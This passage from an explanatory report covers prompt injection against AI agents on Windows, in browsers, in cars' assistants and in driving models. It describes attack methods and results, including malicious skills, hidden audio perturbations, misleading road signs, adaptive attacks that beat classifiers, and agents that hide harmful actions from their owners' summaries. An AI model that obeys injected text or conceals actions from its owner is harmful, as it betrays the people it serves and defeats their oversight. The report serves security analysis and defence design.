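| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
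| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns cover different sets of instructions, so they can be compared only roughly. If each of the five positions had given the attacker an independent 15.9% chance against Opus 4.5, at least one would have succeeded in 58% of cases, but the actual figure was 19.4%. Opus 4.5 seems to have refused mostly the same instructions wherever they were placed, so an attacker would gain little by moving them. Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, did best, so bigger models weren't reliably safer.

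In the other 126 cases, the instruction could be legitimate or malicious depending on the circumstances. For example, a skill for making presentations told the agent to back up every edited file to a certain server. A company might well want that, but if an attacker controlled the server, the backups would be data theft. With no further guidance, agents followed such instructions in 41% (Haiku 4.5) to 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. The paper's most quotable finding, an attack success rate of up to 80%, probably comes from these ambiguous cases, which Schmotz and colleagues hesitate to call failures. It does not measure how often ransomware attacks succeeded.

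The fairer test forbids the action in the system prompt, which lowered the average attack success rate across three models from 47% to 26%. But when the attacker also controlled a sentence in the skill's short description, the rate rose back to 44% despite the prohibition. These averages are lower than the main results for the same models would suggest, and may come from a different selection of cases.

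Attacks also worked better when the malicious part was in a script. The success rate rose from 54% to 72% for the ambiguous instructions and from 54% to 63% for the plainly harmful ones, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. An assistant without permission to run programs doesn't have this risk.

All the tests started with a malicious skill already installed, so they don't measure how often people install one. The makers have since released newer models. But the attacks were simple, and the researchers expect attacks tailored to a particular agent and task to work better.

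The separate account in Windows would block the most extreme attacks in the benchmark, such as deleting the whole file system. It wouldn't block the ransomware if the agent had access to the six folders, because the ransomware locks Word documents, spreadsheets and PDFs, which people keep in Documents. Skills can also spread an attack more widely. An attacker who emails a malicious document needs each victim's agent to read it, but one popular malicious skill can reach everyone who installs it, and their agents may consult it repeatedly.

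### Agents that use the screen or a browser

Skill-Inject is a poor guide to agents that read the screen, such as Copilot Actions. Schmotz and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier benchmarks that put malicious instructions among data, such as *OS-Harm* (2025) for agents that operate a computer and *WASP* (2025) for agents that use the web. Scores from those two benchmarks would describe models that are now old. Chen and colleagues' tests on phones are a rough substitute, because tapping on a phone screen is much the same job for an agent as clicking on a desktop one. But the phone tests don't give a success rate for Copilot Actions, which has Microsoft's own safeguards around the model.

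A browser's built-in agent can do harm even without access to the owner's files. If it works in the owner's normal browser window, it is already signed in to her email, shop accounts and perhaps her bank. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent that can read both sites can copy text from one to the other. It can also click links and buttons, while the chat sidebar that Greshake and colleagues attacked in Edge, the browser that comes with Windows, was mostly limited to conversation.

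The agent workspace has an advantage here because a browser running under the agent's account should start without the owner's cookies, the small files that keep her signed in. An injected instruction then can't make the agent open her email unless she has signed it in. Many useful tasks require her to do that, and the separate account then no longer protects her mailbox.

The assistant that comes with a Mac can do less. Hughes (2026), in *A guide to agentic AI*, argued after Microsoft's developer conference in June that the company's plans for agents set Windows apart from macOS. Siri AI acts through declared functions, so injected text can't make it click through arbitrary programs. That limit doesn't apply to coding agents the owner installs, such as Claude Code, which are the same kind of agent that did badly in Skill-Inject.

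### Does the warning shift responsibility to the user?

Microsoft's support page recommends that users understand the security risks before they turn the agent on. Critics object that this shifts responsibility to users, who are much less able than Microsoft to judge the danger. Users can't tell by looking at a PDF whether it contains text that will mislead a model, and reading every document first would remove much of the reason to use an agent.

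The objection is stronger for shared computers, because one administrator reads the warning and turns the setting on for everybody, including people who have never seen it. Windows now asks for consent before an agent opens the six folders, but that request is about access to files, and a person could approve it without having heard of prompt injection. Professional administrators are also "seeing red" over Copilot's new powers, according to the headline of *Microsoft insiste avec Copilot*.

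Microsoft replies that it doesn't rely on the warning alone. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the company pointed out that Copilot Actions is off by default and promised more detailed security controls before any broad release. A year later, when announcing MXC, Logan Iyer, who runs the Windows platform, said that an agent cannot be its own security authority. He was in effect accepting much of the criticism, since rules enforced outside the model still apply when neither the model nor its owner has noticed an attack.

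This is a reasonable answer for the Insiders, who volunteered to test unfinished software and had to turn the feature on themselves. It is less convincing for the Copilot features due on ordinary PCs, unless Microsoft also runs those in containers. Until it does, home users' main protection will be a permission request they answer before the agent has read anything.

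## What could an attacker reach through a car's assistant?

A car's assistant can do much less than a desktop agent. It acts through a short list of functions, such as setting the temperature or sending a text, and it can't normally download a program and run it. Whether an attacker could get from those functions to the brakes depends mainly on how the car's computers are connected.

### The computers inside a car

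A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that control parts such as the engine, brakes and door locks. Many of them communicate over a controller area network, or CAN, where each unit broadcasts its messages to all the others. In the original design, nothing in a message proves which unit sent it, so a malicious computer on the same network as the brakes can imitate the legitimate units.

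Carmakers reduce this danger by splitting the car's electronics into several networks. The infotainment computer runs the centre screen, plays music, shows maps and usually connects to the internet. A gateway normally sits between this computer and the networks that carry steering and braking commands. The gateway is a computer that should pass on only the kinds of message the carmaker has approved. The assistant's software runs on the infotainment computer or, with Android Auto, on the driver's phone, and the language model usually runs on a remote server.

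This separation has failed before. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. They got in through the infotainment system and rewrote the software on a chip that linked that system to the car's CAN. They could then disable the brakes at low speed. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

Miller and Valasek used ordinary software flaws to attack the Jeep, which had no language model. Prompt injection can make an assistant misuse any function it has, but if the carmaker hasn't connected the assistant to the brakes, an attacker would also need ordinary software flaws to reach them.

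### What current assistants control

Google says Gemini can find places and traffic information, play music, summarise messages and help the driver reply, according to Kumari's *Cars with Google built-in get Gemini for natural interactions, car control*. Google says it can also change the temperature and the defroster, report an electric car's battery level, and answer questions from the owner's manual. GM TechLink describes much the same functions for GM's cars, including reading texts aloud and changing the climate settings.

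Neither list includes steering, braking or acceleration. This doesn't guarantee that Gemini can't control them, because the lists describe what Gemini is for, not what it is prevented from doing. On its help page, Google tells drivers to check their owner's manual because settings and functions differ by carmaker and region. Google also warns against relying on Gemini for safety-related matters.

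Volkswagen was more explicit when it announced ChatGPT for its IDA assistant in 2024, saying that ChatGPT would have no access to vehicle data. IDA could control the air conditioning, navigation and entertainment, and it passed ChatGPT only the questions it couldn't answer itself. In that design, an injected instruction that reached ChatGPT could produce a misleading answer but couldn't turn up the heating. Gemini is more exposed because it can both read a stranger's text and operate parts of the car.

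The version of Android that runs inside cars has a standard list of vehicle properties that software can read or change if it has permission. The list includes cabin temperature, but also settings for driver-assistance features such as lane keeping. The carmaker decides which properties to support and which programs may use them, so a future assistant could gain a more dangerous function without any change to the car's wiring.

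An attacker could do some harm even with the assistant's present functions, by changing the destination, playing something very loud, or switching off the defroster on a cold morning. Data theft is probably the greater risk. Even without access to the brakes, an assistant that reads and sends texts meets all three of Willison's conditions.

An attacker could also use the assistant's voice to deceive the driver. Gemini answers questions about the car's battery and warning lights, so a driver may well believe it if it announces a fault and tells her to pull over. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* gives a similar example for phones, in which the assistant reports a system error and asks the owner to run a fix.

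### How outside content gets in

Text messages are the simplest way for an attacker to reach the assistant. Anyone with the driver's number can send one, and drivers have a good reason to ask the assistant for a summary instead of picking up the phone.

An attacker could also reach mail and calendars, because Google is connecting Gemini in cars to the driver's Google apps. Gadget Hacks repeats one of Google's examples for drivers, in which Gemini finds the location of a child's soccer game in a long Gmail thread. Gemini has to read what other people wrote in the thread to find it. Prompt injections in calendar invitations have already worked against Gemini on phones.

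Searches bring in text from people who may not know the driver. In an example on Google's product page, a driver asks for highly rated restaurants along her route with outdoor seating, and Gemini uses Google Maps to find three with patios. Maps contains descriptions by owners and reviews by customers. It isn't clear how much of that text the model receives, but if it receives reviews, an attacker could plant an instruction in one to reach people driving on a particular road, though he couldn't choose which drivers.

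Sound can also carry instructions, since the microphone picks up passengers, the radio and podcasts as well as the driver. An assistant normally listens only after a wake phrase or a button press. But Google also offers Gemini Live in cars, in beta, for open-ended conversations that the driver can interrupt. The longer the microphone stays open, the more other sounds it can pick up.

A paired phone adds every channel that can reach the phone to the car's attack surface. With Android Auto, those channels are the whole attack surface, because the car uses the phone's assistant. Researchers quoted by Kaspersky call that surface "effectively infinite" because Gemini on Android can read any notification. If Gemini in the car reads the same long-term memory as Gemini on the phone, a false memory planted long before a journey, like the one in SafeBreach's test, could take effect while the user is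 driving.

### Why a driver is a weak check

A phone owner can, in principle, protect herself by reading a confirmation request before she taps "yes", but a driver mostly has to listen. Guidelines from the US road safety agency advise carmakers to design tasks that require no single glance away from the road longer than two seconds, and no more than twelve seconds of looking in total. That isn't long enough to compare an email with the attachment the assistant proposes to send.

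A spoken request for confirmation has other weaknesses. To be useful, it should include the recipient and the full text of the message, but drivers will find this tedious and makers will want to shorten it. A short version such as "Shall I send it?" doesn't reveal that the recipient has changed. A driver who misses a word while changing lanes has to ask to hear it again. If the assistant can't tell voices apart, a passenger or the radio might answer for her.

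Injected instructions are harder to notice when the assistant summarizes messages. A driver who hears "Your brother is running late" doesn't know what else the message contained. On a phone, she might open it and notice a strange paragraph at the end. In a car, the attacker hardly needs to hide the instruction, as long as the assistant doesn't read it aloud.

SafeBreach's silent link exploited the same weakness on phones. An attack that depends on the owner not looking at the screen is more likely to work on a driver than on someone sitting at home.

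### Has anyone attacked a production car's assistant?

No published research seems to demonstrate prompt injection against the assistant in a production car. This isn't strong evidence that the assistants are safe, because Gemini reached cars with Google built-in only in April 2026, and car hackers often present their work in conference talks before anyone writes a paper.

Security companies have published hypothetical attacks on cars' assistants. In VicOne's *Invisible Commands, Real Consequences*, a driver's assistant reads out a message that contains text people can't see. VicOne, which sells security products to carmakers, doesn't report testing this on a car, but the scenario uses a real technique. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes characters that a screen doesn't show or that change the order in which it displays the others, and researchers have used them to get past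 models' safety rules.

The scenario is plausible because Gemini on phones has followed instructions in notifications, and Gemini in cars reads messages. Nobody has publicly established how often the car version follows instructions in those messages, or whether Google and the carmakers have added defences that the phone version lacks.

### Which commands should the assistant execute?

*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can correctly decide which commands a car should carry out when there is no attack. Each of its 202 written scenarios gave the model a command, the speaker's role, whether the car had confirmed the speaker's identity, what the car was doing, and which functions were available. The model also received a set of rules for making the decision.

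The model had to choose one of seven responses:

- execute the command
- refuse it
- ask what the speaker meant
- ask for confirmation
- leave the action to the driver's own controls
- start an emergency response
- make no tool call, because the car lacks the function

When the car is parked, the assistant should set the temperature to 72 degrees if the driver asks, but it should ask for confirmation if a passenger wants all the doors unlocked. If the driver asks it to turn off lane assist at highway speed, it should leave her to do that by hand.

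The main safety metric was the number of "false executes", cases in which the model chose to carry out a command that called for another response. This could happen in 161 scenarios. In the other 41, the command was fine, and the test measured how often the model refused it anyway.

| Model | Chose the right response | Wrongly executed | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 3.7% (6 of 161) | 41.5% |
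| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 13.7% (22 of 161) | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 1.2% (2 of 161) | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 1.9% (3 of 161) | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 1.2% (2 of 161) | 0% |

The two Llama models are small enough to run on a cheap graphics card, so of the five they are the closest to what a carmaker might run inside a car. The smaller one looks safer in the third column mainly because it refused so many commands. When the researchers replaced its detailed rules with general advice about safety, it executed no commands wrongly but refused all 41 acceptable ones, so a driver would soon stop using it.

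The three larger models made so few wrong executions that we can't rank them. With two errors in 161, the true rate for scenarios like these could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 4%. Most of their mistakes were harmless in that the model chose the wrong way of not executing an action. They had particular trouble with actions that belong to the driver's own controls, getting 65% to 85% of those right.

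These figures don't measure how often dangerous errors happen on the road. Four-fifths of the scenarios contain a command that the car shouldn't simply execute, whereas real drivers mostly ask for music and directions. Afroze and colleagues also decided the right answers themselves, using the same rules they gave to the models. The measure counts a trivial wrong execution the same as a serious one.

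The benchmark also does not test prompt injection. The researchers assume that the car has transcribed the command correctly and knows who spoke. The closest they come to including an attacker is a signal that a command may be a replayed recording. In an injection, which is another case of the confused deputy problem, the assistant itself would issue the false command after reading a stranger's text. The car would then probably record the request as the driver's, and a check on the speaker's identity would let it through.

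The researchers conclude that ordinary software, separate from the model, should check permissions and the state of the vehicle before the car carries out a request. A rule that keeps the doors locked at highway speed works whether the request came from the driver, a child or a text message. But it doesn't prevent the misuse of actions that are acceptable at any speed, such as sending someone the driver's location.

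### Instructions hidden in sound

Attacks on voice assistants through sound are older than language-model assistants. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University demonstrated DolphinAttack, which shifted a spoken command up to ultrasound, too high for people to hear. An ordinary microphone's electronics turned part of the signal back into audible frequencies, so the assistant received the command. The attack worked on several phone assistants and an Audi's navigation system. A year later, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that small changes to a recording could make a speech recogniser transcribe it as any phrase they chose.

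These attacks fooled the part of the system that turns sound into words, and the attacker could then use only commands that the assistant already supported. Some newer models take in sound directly, without a transcript, and can continue from it as they would from text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked these models with a method they call AudioHijack, described in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*.

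The attacker supplies a recording without knowing what the user will ask about it. He first chooses the output he wants from the model, such as a tool call that downloads a file. A program then makes small changes to the recording, measures whether they make that output more likely, and repeats this a few thousand times. It optimizes the recording against 100 different user requests so that the result won't depend on any one of them. It also favors changes that shift the model's attention, meaning the weight it gives each part of its input, from the user's request to the recording.

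Finally, the program shapes the changes to resemble the echo of a room. Earlier methods added noise that people could hear as a hiss, but a listener may mistake a slight echo for a poor recording. Music hid the changes particularly well, which is a concern for cars because people often play music in them.

The researchers tested 13 models that anyone can download, using requests the program hadn't trained on. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. On three models that can call tools, the recordings triggered web searches, downloads, and emails containing the user's calendar. One small model, Voxtral-Mini, often requested confirmation before sending the email, which cut the success rate for that attack to 59%.

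The researchers also sent recordings to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, and caused unauthorised tool calls in 58%, 65% and 41% of attempts. They had no local copy of the model with the lowest rate to test recordings on, so they used recordings made for a smaller related model. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers selected recordings that had already worked on their own computers. They also defined the tools for the test, including the one that sent email.

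This attack would be harder to carry out in a car. The researchers gave the models digital audio and did not test the attack on phones, speakers or cars. In a car, the sound would have to travel from a loudspeaker to a microphone through engine noise and conversation, which could destroy the small changes made to the audio. The assistant would also have to be listening, and its software would have to pass the audio itself to the model. If the software turns speech into text first, this attack mostly fails, although older attacks on speech recognition might still work.

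The attacker also needs access to the inner workings of the target model or a closely related one, and the paper reports that attacks transfer poorly between families of models. Google doesn't publish Gemini for download. Assistants that carmakers build on open models would be easier to attack in this respect.

An attacker who overcame these obstacles could reach many cars at once. DolphinAttack needed a transmitter within a couple of metres of the device, but an altered recording could go out in a podcast or an advertisement. The recording could be short, since a 10-second one succeeded at least 75% of the time against Voxtral-Mini. In a 10-minute recording, altering 15 seconds worked in 58% of attempts on the smallest model, and altering 30 seconds worked in 89%.

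*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes command injection, which makes a machine act, from prompt injection, which affects what a model writes. AudioHijack shows that this distinction is hard to maintain for assistants with tools, because what the model writes is the command.

### Text in the road scene

Researchers have proposed using language models to drive cars as well as to talk to the driver. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text, receives images from the car's cameras and produces a decision such as "brake" or a path for the next few seconds. Researchers hope it will cope with rare situations that engineers didn't foresee. The model can also read text in the images, and an attacker can put text where the cameras will see it.

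*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt injection through signs. One target was DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about six camera images and then requests a driving decision. In one scene, the car is waiting while pedestrians cross, and the attacker wants it to move. The first signs failed because the model detected the pedestrians and stopped, but the same wording in different colours worked.

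Their method, CHAI, therefore searches for the sign's wording and appearance together. It tries combinations on a set of images, checks which ones change the model's answer, and then tries more like them. The attacker needs to be able to query the model and to know the developer's instructions to it, but doesn't need access to its inner workings. The researchers then tested the signs on images that the search hadn't used.

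They also printed signs for a small robot vehicle with a camera. Another robot blocked its path, so the right decision was to stop. The attack succeeded if the model decided to proceed.

| Test and model | Unsafe or wrong decision without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new images, InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, sign on the other vehicle, GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
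| Robot, sign on the other vehicle, InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, sign to one side, GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot, sign to one side, InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, an open model, looks more resistant, but on the DriveLM images it gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even when the image contained no sign. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to attack because it reads text better. In one robot test, GPT-4o recommended moving forward because the sign suggested it was safe, even though its explanation mentioned that this could cause a collision. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on the DriveLM images, so people nearby might not understand them.

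There is still little research on such attacks against machines that act in the physical world. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls CHAI the first academic exploration of them. This slightly overstates its novelty, since CHAI was compared with SceneTAP, an earlier method that also places misleading text in real scenes. *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) found little work on the security of language models in transport, and most of what it found concerned models that process images.

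*RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a different kind of injection test. Several driving models had to predict the car's path at 5,689 moments from 250 scenes in recorded drives. The attack put a malicious phrase directly into the model's text prompt. An attacker would already need some way into the car's software to do this, so we can learn little about signs from this test.

The attack's main effect was to stop the models from producing a usable path. Invalid outputs ranged from 673 (12%) for a version of a system called DriveVLM to 2,916 (51%) for the researchers' own model. When their model did produce a path, it was about as accurate as before. So the attack could leave a car without a usable path, but the test didn't show that an attacker could choose where the car went.

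A defence the researchers had designed for bad weather and faulty sensors reduced their model's invalid outputs from 2,916 to 32. It adjusts the model using a small sample of test cases before the main test, so the model may have adapted to this particular phrase. The researchers didn't report trying a different phrase afterwards.

Ordinary conversation also caused problems. The researchers added made-up talk between people in the car, such as an argument over a map, to the models' prompts. Most of the models handled this well, but their version of OpenEMMA gave 2,919 invalid outputs, more than it gave under attack. A driving model that also listens to the cabin might therefore fail even without an attacker.

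None of these experiments involved a production car. CHAI used images and a small robot. Liao and colleagues used recordings and rebuilt two of the systems themselves, on a single base model, because most such systems are closed. But such systems may be closer to use in real cars than these experiments suggest. The original DriveVLM paper, co-written by engineers from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, reported in 2024 that a version of the system had been deployed on a production vehicle. In that version, the language model worked alongside a conventional driving system, so a misleading sign would have to affect the car's behaviour despite the conventional system. In CHAI, the model alone decided whether the robot should stop.

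## How well do defences work, and how fast do they reach devices?

Developers defend an assistant in five main ways. They train the model to ignore injected instructions, screen what it reads with a separate classifier, ask the owner to confirm sensitive actions, restrict the assistant's tools and data, and design the system so that untrusted content can't determine which actions the assistant takes. The first two make the model harder to fool, while the other three limit what an attacker gains by fooling it.

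Many of these defences did very well when their inventors tested them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests are misleading because they mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones, while a real attacker can study a defence and write something new. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking. They attacked each one with a program that proposed malicious text, measured how close it came to working, and revised it. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most of them had found attack success rates near zero.

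The program had advantages that someone attacking a stranger's phone would lack: plenty of computing power and, when attacking a classifier, access to how confident the classifier was that the text was malicious. The researchers reply that a defence isn't secure if anyone with a few days of computing time can break it. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

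### Training and warnings

The simplest defence is to tell the model which text to trust. *Spotlighting* separates instructions from data with special markers, and *prompt sandwiching* repeats the owner's request after the untrusted content to keep the model on that task. Both were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading planted instructions. The benchmark's ready-made attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a required first step in the owner's task, so reminding the model of the task doesn't help.

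Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection by showing it many injected instructions and rewarding it for ignoring them. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96%. They compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks learned to resist only those attacks. Generating new attacks against the model throughout training helped, but the model still resisted only the kinds of attack that the training covered.

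A more recent experiment suggests that trained models can miss injected instructions that look like part of the task. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a model always ignored ten obvious kinds of injected instruction to reveal a secret. When the researchers reworded the request to read like part of the task, the model leaked the secret in 52% of attempts on average. The standard deviation was 45 percentage points, so most wordings probably worked either nearly always or hardly ever. An attacker who finds a wording that works can therefore succeed much more often than the average.

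### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads content before the assistant does, or checks the assistant's output, and blocks anything suspicious. Makers like classifiers because they can add one without retraining the main model. Nasr and colleagues tested four and got past three of them, including Google's Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like dull office notices, and a classifier that blocked all such notices would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

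Blocking legitimate content can make an agent much less useful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that adding a detector to an agent running on GPT-4o cut the share of tasks it completed under attack from 61% to 32%. GPT-4o is an old model, and some of this loss came from correct detections, since an agent can't use information in an email the detector has blocked. But a maker still has to choose how sensitive to make the detector, and false alarms matter because malicious items are so rare.

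The hypothetical phones described earlier each read ten outside items a day, and one item in a million is malicious. If a classifier wrongly blocks one harmless item in a thousand, each owner loses an item about every hundred days, which is tolerable. But the classifier would raise about a thousand false alarms for every malicious item. If the phone showed a warning each time, owners would soon learn that the warnings are nearly always wrong.

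Another method, MELON, checks the assistant's behaviour instead of the text. It runs the model a second time with the owner's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the content. MELON resembles one of the five defences that Nassi and colleagues proposed for Gemini. The adaptive program beat MELON in 76% of attempts without a description of how it worked. When given one, the program found text that had different effects in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

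Classifiers still stop careless attackers, and they can help a well-trained model. Anthropic tested Claude in a browser against an attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. For Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The company said even 1% was a meaningful risk. The test percentages are shares of individual attempts, so the share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher.

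*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that layers of defence are worthwhile because they check different points in the path from outside text to action. If a classifier misses 10% of attacks and the model follows 2%, then 0.2% succeed, provided the two failures are independent. An adaptive attacker makes the failures dependent by searching for text that gets past both defences, and Nasr and colleagues found such text even with several classifiers in place.

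### Confirmation requests

A confirmation request works only if the owner understands what they are approving, and SafeBreach showed how an attacker can misdirect the owner's "yes". Protection also depends on which part of the system decides when to ask. Apple's operating system can require confirmation based on a function's known side effects, while other systems give the model a written policy and rely on it to decide when to ask.

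OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests such a policy in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, though not specifically against prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of tests without the policy and 8.0% with it. For the newer Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). So the policy mainly helped the more error-prone model. It might help less against prompt injection, because the attacker can try to persuade the model that no confirmation is necessary.

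Microsoft's goals for Windows include having users approve every query for their data and every action an agent takes. If Microsoft applied this literally, a user who asked an agent to sort 500 photos could get hundreds of requests and would probably stop reading them. Microsoft also suggests letting users approve a whole plan at the start. This avoids the repeated requests, but users give their approval before the agent has read anything.

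Owners can't count on noticing an attack afterwards either. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which attackers usually had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times. In one scenario, an agent looking for urgent emails marked a message about a contract deadline as read and gave the owner a normal-looking summary that left it out.

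### Limits on tools and data

One defence against prompt injection is to withhold tools the assistant doesn't need, so that it can't misuse them. One version, the tool filter, has a model choose the tools a task requires before the assistant reads any outside text. If the owner asks for a summary of her messages, the filter leaves out the tool for sending mail, so an injected instruction to forward the inbox fails. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) lists the tool filter among the standard defences.

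The filter doesn't help when the attacker wants to misuse a tool that the task requires. An agent that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, so the attack on the contract deadline would still work. Similarly, an assistant whose owner asks it to reply to a message must be able to send one.

To prevent data theft, a developer can restrict where data may go. In *The Framing Gap*, a list of permitted destinations worked much better than a guard that searched outgoing text for secret data, because the list didn't depend on recognising the secret. The guard stopped every attack that sent the secret in plain form, but missed 33% of attacks that used a simple letter-substitution code it hadn't been built to recognise. Companies can write a list of destinations for an office agent that uses five internal services. Writing one for a phone is harder, because its owner expects to write to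 new people and open new websites all the time.

### CaMeL

The most ambitious defences let a model read untrusted content but prevent that content from determining which actions follow. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, describes several. CaMeL separates control flow from data flow, and Microsoft's FIDES labels data by how far it can be trusted and applies rules based on those labels.

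*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a defence that uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs code line by line. Together they handle requests from a device's owner, such as "Email Dana the file she asked for in her last message."

1. The planning model sees only the owner's request and the list of tools. It writes a short program: fetch Dana's last message, have the other model extract the file name, find that file, look up Dana's address in the contacts and send the file there.
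2. The interpreter starts to run the program and fetches the message.
3. The reading model receives the message and returns a file name. It has no tools. If the message also contains an instruction to send the owner's passwords to someone else, the reading model can't add that step to the program.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before it sends anything, it checks a security policy written in ordinary code. Here, the policy might say that a file whose name came from a message may go only to people who already have access to it, and that anything else needs the owner's approval.

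This comes close to the parameterised query that Willison hoped for in 2022. The program is the command, and Dana's message only supplies a value. In Apple's terms, separating the two models prevents action poisoning, because the plan is complete before the assistant reads any untrusted text. Data poisoning is still possible, since the message could name the owner's tax return instead of the holiday photos. The policy can catch this by using the interpreter's record of where the name came from.

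On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a drop of about one-twelfth. That drop is modest for an office agent, but AgentDojo's tasks may not resemble what people ask a phone to do. CaMeL has trouble when the plan depends on the content of outside text. If the owner says, "Do whatever my landlord asks in this email," the planning model can't write a complete program without reading the email.

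CaMeL also can't tell whether text is true, so it would not have stopped SafeBreach's attack, in which Gemini only read aloud a fake message from a manager. And somebody has to write CaMeL's policies. Policies that are too loose let poisoned data through, and ones that are too strict produce so many approval requests that the owner stops reading them.

CaMeL also suits assistants that call declared functions better than agents that control the screen. Siri AI, for example, has a list of actions with known inputs, which a planning model can use to write a program. An agent that controls the screen usually has to look at each page before it can choose where to tap next, and the page may contain a stranger's text, so the Doubao phone would be much harder to protect with CaMeL.

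None of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* was of this kind. Five of its researchers also worked on CaMeL, so they had an interest in showing that other approaches fail, but the attacks they report are real. *The Framing Gap* supports the general idea with a separate experiment. Separating the planner from a reader that cannot take actions stopped the paper's reworded attacks, but just putting instructions and data in separate channels did not.

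### How many attempts does an attacker get?

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 63%

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so extra tries helped less and less.

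The success of prompt injection also depends on the kind of agent. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, which is closer to what a phone or desktop agent does, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

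Models became considerably better at resisting prompt injection later in the year. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes rates from the model's July system card, the developer's report on its safety tests. OpenAI published its card for Astra in September. Both cards use benchmarks of attacks that people had written for Gray Swan's competitions.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Reported by |
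|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Schneier |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |

The two cards give different rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so their tests weren't quite the same, and we can't conclude that Opus 5 is about four times as resistant as Astra. Comparisons within one card are safer. Opus 5 was ten times as resistant as Sol in one card, and Astra was about three times as resistant as Sol in the other.

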